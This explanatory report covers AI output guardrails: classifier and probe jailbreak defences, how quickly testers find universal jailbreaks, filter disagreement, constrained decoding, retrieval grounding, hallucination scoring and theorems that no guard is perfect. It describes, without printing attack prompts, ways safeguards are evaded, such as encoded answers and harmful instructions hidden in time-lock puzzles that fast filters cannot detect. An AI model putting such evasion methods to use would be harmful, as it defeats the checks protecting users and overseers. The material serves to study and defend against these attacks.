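To save money, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because each led to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the two-stage design cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

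In the final version, a probe does the first screening. Its training examples had labels only for whole exchanges. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening before one of them turns dangerous, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not stop a reply.

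In live traffic the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

These scores have not yet been converted into probabilities, so zero means even odds. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the total is −0.8, or a 31% probability of harm. On recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier together did better than two classifiers, partly because their errors overlapped less.

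Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows. The first row shows their later implementation of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the original's.

| System | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, prompt and output scored separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
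| Output scored together with prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The 0.05% refusal rate, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

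The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. A vulnerability counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

The cost savings are clear, but the security gains are less certain because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts even if the final system were no better than the two-stage one, and a 12% chance if it were no better than the 2025 design.

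Participants in the reward programme found no single jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The clean result for the final system came from the same kind of programme, which is another reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues also report that faults in the surrounding software sometimes let attacks through, however good the classifiers were.

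All these figures concern a handful of weapons topics, which are unusually easy to filter. Few ordinary users ask how to make a nerve agent, and specialists can describe fairly precisely what a dangerous answer would contain. A filter for defamation or hate speech would need its own constitution and examples, and would face many more borderline cases. The results are not evidence that it would refuse only one request in 2,000.

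### How long skilled attackers need

Government testers have measured how much work it takes to defeat deployed safeguards, which usually combine filters and trained refusals. The most extensive published figures come from the UK AI Security Institute. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, includes the same roughly 40-fold increase, according to the technology news site UKTN (2025).

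The team had nevertheless broken every model it tried, and protection varied by topic. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training for selected topics, which would also explain why other topics are less protected.

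The results from 2026 don't show a steady rise in the time needed to jailbreak AI systems. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, according to the news site The Decoder, needed six hours of work to find a jailbreak that covered every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

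Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, a few within hours. Penligent, a security company, attributes this to OpenAI's own report on the model. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

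*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the group's July 2026 test, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The result for GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's, because OpenAI had repaired the reported weaknesses by then and the two groups may have differed in skill, time and methods.

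A filter that takes a specialist a few hours to get past deters a casual user but not a determined group. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it until the provider notices. The provider can shorten that period by investigating accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers.

Some reported jailbreaks don't involve a model's filters. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model past its own refusals and left the separate classifiers working. Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of that model's biology safeguards after its limited release. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse over 90%.

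### Filters that disagree

On everyday subjects, filters often differ in which text they flag as harmful. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven filters on about 308,000 English sentences from the web in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Four were designed to clean training data (two word lists and two trained classifiers), and three were language models that act as judges (Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge).

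The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge scored 0.60 with each other, but only 0.30 and 0.34 with Llama Guard. Both agreed more closely with a simple list of sexual words, at about 0.50, than with Llama Guard.

Much of this reflects different policies. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage rules. Of the sentences that it labelled "unsafe" but none of the four data-cleaning filters flagged, 69% were labelled for intellectual property or privacy. MD-Judge labelled sentences unsafe mostly for toxicity and the portrayal of social groups. A deployer that installs a ready-made filter therefore also adopts the developer's output policy, which may differ from the deployer's own.

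The errors may also affect some groups of people more than others. Among sentences that at least one data-cleaning filter had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30% of those mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. The largest gap was between sentences mentioning Central Americans, at 96%, and those mentioning people from other regions, at 26%. But 99% of the sentences about Central Americans also contained a word from the sexual word list, so many may have come from pornography or advertisements for sex work. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of mentioning a group from the effect of the sentence's subject.

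Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the data-cleaning filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the judge models flagged. These figures probably overstate the problem for a chatbot, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed and asked whether to remove a text from training data, not whether a chatbot should be allowed to write it. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

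### Missing context and other languages

Some harmful requests are hard to filter because the same words can serve a legitimate purpose. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. A criminal might send an identical request, and a classifier can't establish from the text who is asking or whether the systems' owner has agreed. Anthropic aims to block the whole high-risk group on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access to legitimate users.

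Harm can also build up over several exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A filter that scores each exchange separately may pass every step. OpenAI has given its monitoring systems more context for accounts it considers high-risk.

There is less evidence about how well filters work in languages other than English. The Jev study and the audit used only English text. Anthropic trained its classifier on translated examples, but its published results don't give separate figures for each language. A furniture shop with many Turkish-speaking customers would have to test its filter on Turkish messages, including harmless ones, before relying on it.

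Even a filter that worked equally well in every language would let through the mistaken promise of returns within 30 days. To catch it, the software would have to compare the reply with the shop's returns policy.

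## Can the format, the sources or the truth of an output be controlled?

Format is the easiest property of a reply to guarantee. Many systems pass a model's output directly to other software, which can use it only if it follows an exact layout. If the furniture shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, for example, the payment program might require a single labelled number in JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs. The shop describes that layout in a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields and the kind of value each may hold.

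### Blocking tokens that break the format

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before drawing each token, the software works out which tokens are still allowed, sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If pᵢ is a token's original probability and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

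p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Z if token i is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Suppose a customer returns a lamp that cost $120, and the schema requires the refund to be a number between 0 and 500. The model has written the field's label and has four candidates for the next token. If each number is a single token, Z is 0.42 + 0.18, or 0.6.

| Next token | Original probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
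| "300" | 42% | Yes | 70% |
| "120" (correct) | 18% | Yes | 30% |
| "about" | 30% | No | 0% |
| "900" | 10% | No | 0% |

The refund is now certain to have a valid format. The correct amount, $120, is more likely than before, but so is $300, which is still more than twice as likely as $120. The payment program would accept either amount.

A badly chosen limit can also exclude the correct answer. If a customer returns an $800 sofa and the limit is lower, the software blocks the correct amount and the model has to write a different number. The schema should therefore include an alternative, such as a value that sends the case to an employee.

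Providers sell constrained decoding as a standard feature. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises replies that always match the schema. That promise may not cover the shop's refund limit, because most of Anthropic's programming tools remove minimum and maximum values from the schema before Claude receives it and put them in the field's description instead. Only some check the reply against the original limits afterwards. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, also lists numerical limits as unsupported. It does support lists of permitted values, but a line of ordinary code that rejects any refund above 500 would be simpler.

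### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Several studies have found that models reason less well when they have to write in JSON. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) argues that most of this loss comes from the prompt and the format rather than from blocking tokens. In its tests of open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from excluding impossible answers. For example, one task was to join the last letters of four names, so the software allowed only four-letter answers.

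The proof follows the lamp example. If the reasoning before the answer is fixed and the schema permits the correct answer, constrained decoding cannot lower that answer's probability, because it divides the probability by a number no greater than 1.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) nevertheless reports a large loss of accuracy in small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt just asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct. When a schema was enforced during decoding, only 48% were correct, although every entry in both versions had a valid form. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute request.

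The two results are hard to reconcile. The model was already writing valid JSON, so blocking only invalid text should have changed little. Perhaps the decoder forced spacing or a field order that the model would not have chosen. The effect also varied between models, and one of the three in Ray's main test became more accurate under a schema.

Both studies support letting the model reason in ordinary text and constraining only the final answer. Accuracy stayed at 91.5% when Ray reformatted the freely written calendar entries afterwards. One such method added fewer than 15 tokens per answer in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

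### Answering from supplied documents

The shop's chatbot took its 30-day promise from its training text. Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model better text to work from. The deployer splits its documents into passages and typically stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the software converts it to numbers the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

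Suppose the returns page raises the score of "14" from 1 to 6 and leaves "30" at 2 and "90" at 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the correct period rises from 24.5% to 98%, which still leaves about one customer in fifty with a wrong answer.

Retrieval can also fail before the model writes anything. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* notes that the collection has to contain the correct information and the search has to be able to find it. If last year's returns page is still in the collection, the chatbot may quote it faithfully. The model can also misread a passage or cite one that doesn't support its claim.

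*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of grounded systems, used more than 200 legal questions to test legal research tools, some of which their vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or that the cited sources don't support. One tool from LexisNexis and one from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated on about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations, but by far less than the advertising implied.

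Those figures are out of date because they describe models from early 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three newer legal tools and ChatGPT each answered about 80% of legal research questions accurately, compared with about 70% for lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test doesn't show how much their products have improved.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

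Grounding is hard for elections because the facts change quickly and differ from state to state. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains that a model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current has to come from web pages that the model finds and chooses.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers, averaging about ten citations each.

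In a sample from October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. The chatbots refused or failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

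The way testers reach a chatbot can also affect the result. The Las Vegas Sun published an account of a January 2024 test in which about 50 experts rated half of the answers from five models inaccurate. The organisers had used developer interfaces, which connect other companies' software to a model, and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. But the developer interface is the relevant one for a business like the furniture shop, which builds its chatbot on it and can't assume that the safeguards of the provider's own app are included.

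A chatbot can also cite a source correctly and still be wrong. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing survey data. By then chatbots had used its numbers in answers about 15 races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). The New York Times and other organisations that compile polls had picked up the same figures, so a preference for reputable sources would not have been enough to keep them out.

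A provider can reduce this risk by choosing the source itself. The newsletter Anchor Change describes OpenAI's plan to take voting deadlines and locations in ChatGPT from the organisation Democracy Works instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

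Error rates alone don't show whether chatbots leave voters worse informed, because people also pick up mistakes from search engines. The UK AI Security Institute found that people in Britain who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as those who used a search engine. This is reassuring about general political knowledge, but less so about registration deadlines, where a single error can keep someone from voting.

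### Why models guess

When a chatbot lacks the information to determine whether a wardrobe will fit in a lift, it often gives a confident answer instead of indicating uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation.

The first part concerns pretraining. A model that produced only true statements could also recognise them, by checking whether it gives a statement a high enough probability. Producing true statements is therefore at least as hard as telling true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, a model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when classifying. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model can only know those it has seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard estimate of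 how often the next fact will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. The second part of the argument is that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a mistake or an "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer models that guess.

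Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. A guess at 30% confidence would then score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points on average, so abstaining is better.

OpenAI published figures with the paper comparing two models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. The proposal also depends on the model estimating reasonably well how likely its answers are to be correct.

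### Disagreement as a warning sign

One way to estimate that likelihood is to ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question repeatedly and used another model to group answers with the same meaning. They then calculated

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten replies from the shop's chatbot divide into seven for 30 days, two for 14 and one for 90, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. A deployer can set a level of H above which the chatbot passes the question to an employee.

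Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method assigned higher uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one about 79% of the time. A similar measure based on wording rather than meaning did so 69% of the time. The improvement is useful, but the method multiplies the computation needed for each answer and still ranks about one pair in five incorrectly.

It also can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. At a temperature of 0.5, the shop's original chatbot, without the returns page, says "30" in 86.7% of its replies, so there is a 24% chance that ten replies will all give the same wrong period. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

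### Removing doubtful claims

A deployer who has confidence scores still needs a way to choose a cutoff. Conformal methods set the cutoff using examples that people have checked, and come with a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into separate claims, score the model's confidence in each and delete those below the cutoff.

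To find the cutoff, the shop might collect 99 past questions with the chatbot's answers and have its staff mark every claim true or false. For each answer, they note the lowest cutoff that would have removed all the false claims. They sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and use the 90th for new answers. If the next question is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. The shop's cutoff therefore has at least a 90% chance of being high enough to remove every false claim from that answer.

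In general, with n checked answers and a tolerated error rate of α, the shop uses the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is then

P(the remaining answer contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α

The proof doesn't require the confidence scores to be accurate, but poor scores make the method delete more true claims along with the false ones. An empty answer contains no errors, so a chatbot that returned only empty answers would satisfy the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto reached guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. At 90%, a shop that sends 10,000 answers can still expect up to about 1,000 of them to contain at least one false claim.

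The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the ones used for calibration. If the shop starts selling kitchens, or changes its returns period to 21 days, the staff have to check a new set of answers. Even without such changes, 90% is an average, so the chatbot could be right far more often about delivery times than about refunds. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) identifies this weakness and adapts the method so that the guarantee also holds within chosen groups of questions.

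### Checking replies against written rules

The shop wrote its refund terms itself, so it can express them as formal rules and doesn't need a statistical estimate. One rule allows refunds only within 14 days of delivery, and a second requires the amount to equal the price paid. Software extracts the relevant facts from the chatbot's draft and tests them against the rules. If the draft promises a refund on a lamp delivered 61 days ago, the software finds a contradiction and blocks the draft. The second rule would also catch the $300 refund on the $120 lamp, which the schema allowed.

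Unlike a conformal guarantee, this check applies to each individual reply and doesn't depend on new questions resembling old ones. But it can test only claims that the rules cover. It can't establish whether a table is solid oak unless that fact is in the shop's records, whereas a conformal method can handle any claim that people can mark true or false.

The logic is exact, but the steps around it may not be. When the input is free text, a language model usually has to translate it into facts that the rules can use. "I'll get that sorted for you" might be a promise of a refund or just a polite phrase, and a wrong translation leads to a wrong verdict. The rules may also misstate the policy. AWS offers automated reasoning checks, and in August 2025 Amazon advertised "up to 99%" accuracy for them. That figure is the vendor's best case, and not every customer should expect to reach it.

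The shop can avoid the translation step for its most important decisions. Its ordinary software can look up the order, apply the 14-day rule and calculate the refund, and the chatbot then only has to pass on the result. A template can insert the amount, so the model never has to write the number.

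## Can any guardrail be perfect?

Every filter described so far makes mistakes. In the technical report *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that for some output policies a perfect guard is impossible, however long engineers work on it. A perfect guard does exist for other policies.

### Decidable policies

A policy is decidable if some algorithm, however slow, can take any text, always finish, and correctly determine whether the policy forbids it. In this report, a guard is a program that reads a prompt and the model's output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every output the policy forbids and no others.

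The theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite string of characters. For such a model, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text. The guard is only guaranteed to be right about outputs that the model gives to a prompt, so they first need a prompt that produces this text. They can find one by trying every combination of prompt and random seed in order, and the search always ends because the model can produce every string. They then give the prompt and the text to the guard and get the right answer. Together, the search and the guard are an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, neither does a perfect guard.

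The same limit applies however engineers build the guard, including when they use a language model as a judge. Even if a guard makes random choices, there is an output it will get wrong at least half the time.

The second part of the theorem is that every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many texts. If a guard misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could attach a list of corrections and make it perfect. A guard that stops everything forbidden can err only by over-blocking, so it blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues warn against treating these errors as harmless, since a blocked text could contain a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. They raise this as a possibility and do not report observing it.

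### Phrases, arithmetic and code

Suppose the furniture shop forbids any reply that contains a phrase on a fixed list. A simple program can check this by reading the reply once, so the policy is decidable and a perfect guard exists. The filter that blocked a question about killing an alarm applied its word list without error, but the list poorly described what the shop wanted to prevent.

No program can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one. Checking that 120 + 45 = 165 is easy. Statements about all numbers are harder, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. However many even numbers a computer tests without finding an exception, it won't have proved that there isn't one. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones. A perfect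 guard would make that list possible, because a program could generate every statement in turn and keep those the guard passed. This limit doesn't affect the shop's invoices, because they involve only particular numbers.

The third policy forbids code that deletes customer records when someone runs it. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes the records if P finishes. The policy forbids the new program exactly when P finishes. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

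*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks even numbers one by one and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any test that anyone could run, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Running the program could show that it is unsafe but never that it is safe.

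The theorem has less force for most output policies, because they are about people rather than programs. Amer and colleagues also consider a policy against messages that lead the recipient to do harm. They prove this policy undecidable for an imaginary recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they note that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Average errors and length limits

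A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong on only a tiny share of the outputs it checks. For any pattern of use and any rate above zero, some guard lets through no forbidden outputs and blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. It could approve a long but finite list of permitted texts that covers nearly all permitted traffic and block everything else. But if the policy is undecidable, no general method can build such guards, because it would have to determine correctly whether each text on the list is permitted.

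Pérez-Acle tested how often the difficulty arises by generating 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, 32 steps missed 0.2%, and 128 steps missed none. These percentages don't apply to models, which don't write code at random, but the results suggest that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the check.

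The theorem also does not apply to a model whose outputs are limited in length. Commercial models stop after some maximum number of tokens, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and a table with the correct verdict for each would be a perfect guard. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. The theorem does not rule out an equally accurate guard that needs far less memory and computation.

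When the output is code that may run for only an hour, a checker can find out what it does by running it for an hour. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster in every case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, which it has time to do if the checker finishes well before the hour is up. In a simulation with eight different time limits, seven faster checkers failed every time against programs written to defeat them, while a checker that used the whole time was always right.

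### Stopping actions instead of judging text

Since prediction is so hard, it may be better to let the program run and watch it. A monitor inspects each action the program attempts and can stop the program before the action happens. Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect monitor exists for any rule that consists of a list of forbidden actions. The monitor stops the program when the next action is on the list, which requires no prediction, but it must be able to see and stop every action.

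The line of code that rejects any refund above $500 is such a monitor, provided that the chatbot can issue refunds only through the payment program. A monitor can't do the same for a written promise of a refund, because delivering the text is itself the violation. The monitor would have to evaluate the text, so the same problem arises as with a guard.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Software can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total. But a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a judge that recognises personal information, and such judges make mistakes. Some rules can't be enforced even by a monitor that sees every action, such as a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the assistant tries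 to make a payment, nobody knows whether the confirmation will follow, and afterwards it is too late to take the payment back.

*NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into checks on an agent's commands. In a test on airline tasks, an agent without the checks broke the rules in 359 of the 413 commands that changed something (87%). With the checks, it broke them in 2 of 28 (7%). The number of compliant changes also fell, from 54 to 26, which may be a cost of the checks, since blocking a bad action does not necessarily help the agent find a good one.

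### Encoded answers and hidden instructions

In the theorem, a policy is a fixed set of texts. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier considered policies that depend on what the reader can extract from a text. They distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. Like Amer and colleagues, they argue that semantic rules about programs are undecidable. They give a second argument for outputs of limited length.

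Suppose a forbidden text stays forbidden when the model encodes it, as long as the user can decode it. Any innocent reply stands for a forbidden one in some code. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter can't rule out that the user will decode a reply into forbidden text, so it has to forbid everything or nothing.

This argument is mathematically sound, but it covers codes that nobody could use. For "Your lamp ships on Tuesday" to decode into a particular recipe, the key would have to contain most of the recipe. Ordinary ciphers usually produce gibberish, which a filter can block, though it will also block some harmless text. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make errors when they transform text, although tools that run code reduce this problem. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users.

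A perfect filter might also exist but be too slow to use. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The proof hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers that would normally determine the wording of an innocent prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. The result depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that such puzzles exist.

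The proof also depends on a model built to look for puzzles and obey them. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), acknowledges that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, which leaves open whether one works for a particular model. It also covers only filters outside the model, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's probes, which read the model's internal activations, though this doesn't show that the probes work.

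Ball and colleagues have a second theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. In that case, the harm must be something neither the model nor the filter can measure, such as the long-term effect of a complicated business plan. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

### Good enough, and for what

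Engineers can reply that guardrails, like locks, don't have to be perfect, only good enough. NIST takes this view in a June 2026 announcement of a new proof about AI guardrails. The agency recommends constantly searching for prompts that defeat the safeguards, making regular updates, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

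The proof behind the announcement supports less than NIST claims. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. But the proof concerns true statements of the form "no short program can produce this prompt", some of which cannot be proved. A filter can recognise a forbidden prompt without proving such a statement, for example by matching a banned phrase. NIST's advice is still sensible, because testers keep breaking real systems.

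Anthropic has similarly argued that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible" for any provider, so it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, citing security concerns. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. During the dispute, experts told Axios that fear of punishment might lead companies to remove abilities that people defending computer systems rely on.

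"Good enough" means little without a number. Amer and colleagues propose that any rule about an output's meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use and adversary it applies to, and who reviews the mistakes. The shop's rule might be that at most one in 10,000 replies to ordinary customers may promise a refund outside the terms. It would also need to limit how often acceptable replies are blocked, because a chatbot that never replied would meet the first target.

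The shop could test this by checking randomly chosen replies. If it found no bad promise in 30,000 of them, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Its staff would have to mark the replies very accurately, though, and Larsen's two AI judges disagreed on about a tenth of the replies they marked. To show that a catastrophic output occurred less than once in a billion replies, the shop would need to check three billion. Forecasting methods can extrapolate from a smaller sample, but testing one directly can't confirm a rate that low.

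A rate measured on ordinary customers also reveals little about attackers. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

expected loss per conversation ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ the chance that the attack succeeds, and λ the smallest loss from a successful attack. If one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs the shop at least $200, the expected loss is at least one cent per conversation, or $10,000 per million. This holds no matter how rarely the filter fails with other customers. Ray makes the related point that an attacker can defeat conformal guarantees by producing violations unlike the examples used for calibration.

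A policy can tolerate a rate of errors without giving permission to break the rule, if it keeps the prohibition absolute and applies the rate only to enforcement. The shop would still be accountable to the one customer in 10,000. The measured errors of real filters are enough reason to write policies this way. The undecidability theorem is not the main reason, since it does not cover real models, which have length limits.

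Parts of a policy may not need an error rate. Pérez-Acle advises phrasing rules, where possible, as steps a system visibly takes before it acts. For example, "Never issue an improper refund" becomes "look up the order and confirm the delivery date before sending a refund command", and software can check every time whether the system took those steps. But a chat message that only promises a refund triggers no command, so the shop still has to choose an error rate for such messages.

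## Who bears the loss under the contract when an output causes harm?

If the furniture shop tolerates one bad refund promise in 10,000 replies, a customer will eventually receive one, and someone will have to pay for it. The shop's contract with the provider determines how much of that loss the shop can pass on, but it doesn't change how likely the model is to write "30 days".

### The clauses that move a loss

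| Clause | Sample wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "The supplier promises that the service will work substantially as its manual describes." | The supplier owes a remedy if the service falls short. |
| Disclaimer | "The supplier provides all outputs as they are and does not promise that they are accurate." | The customer bears the cost of errors. |
| Indemnity | "If a third party sues the customer because an output copies its work, the supplier will pay for the defence and any damages." | The supplier bears the cost of the claims listed. |
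| Liability cap | "Neither party will owe the other more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months." | The injured party bears everything above the ceiling. |
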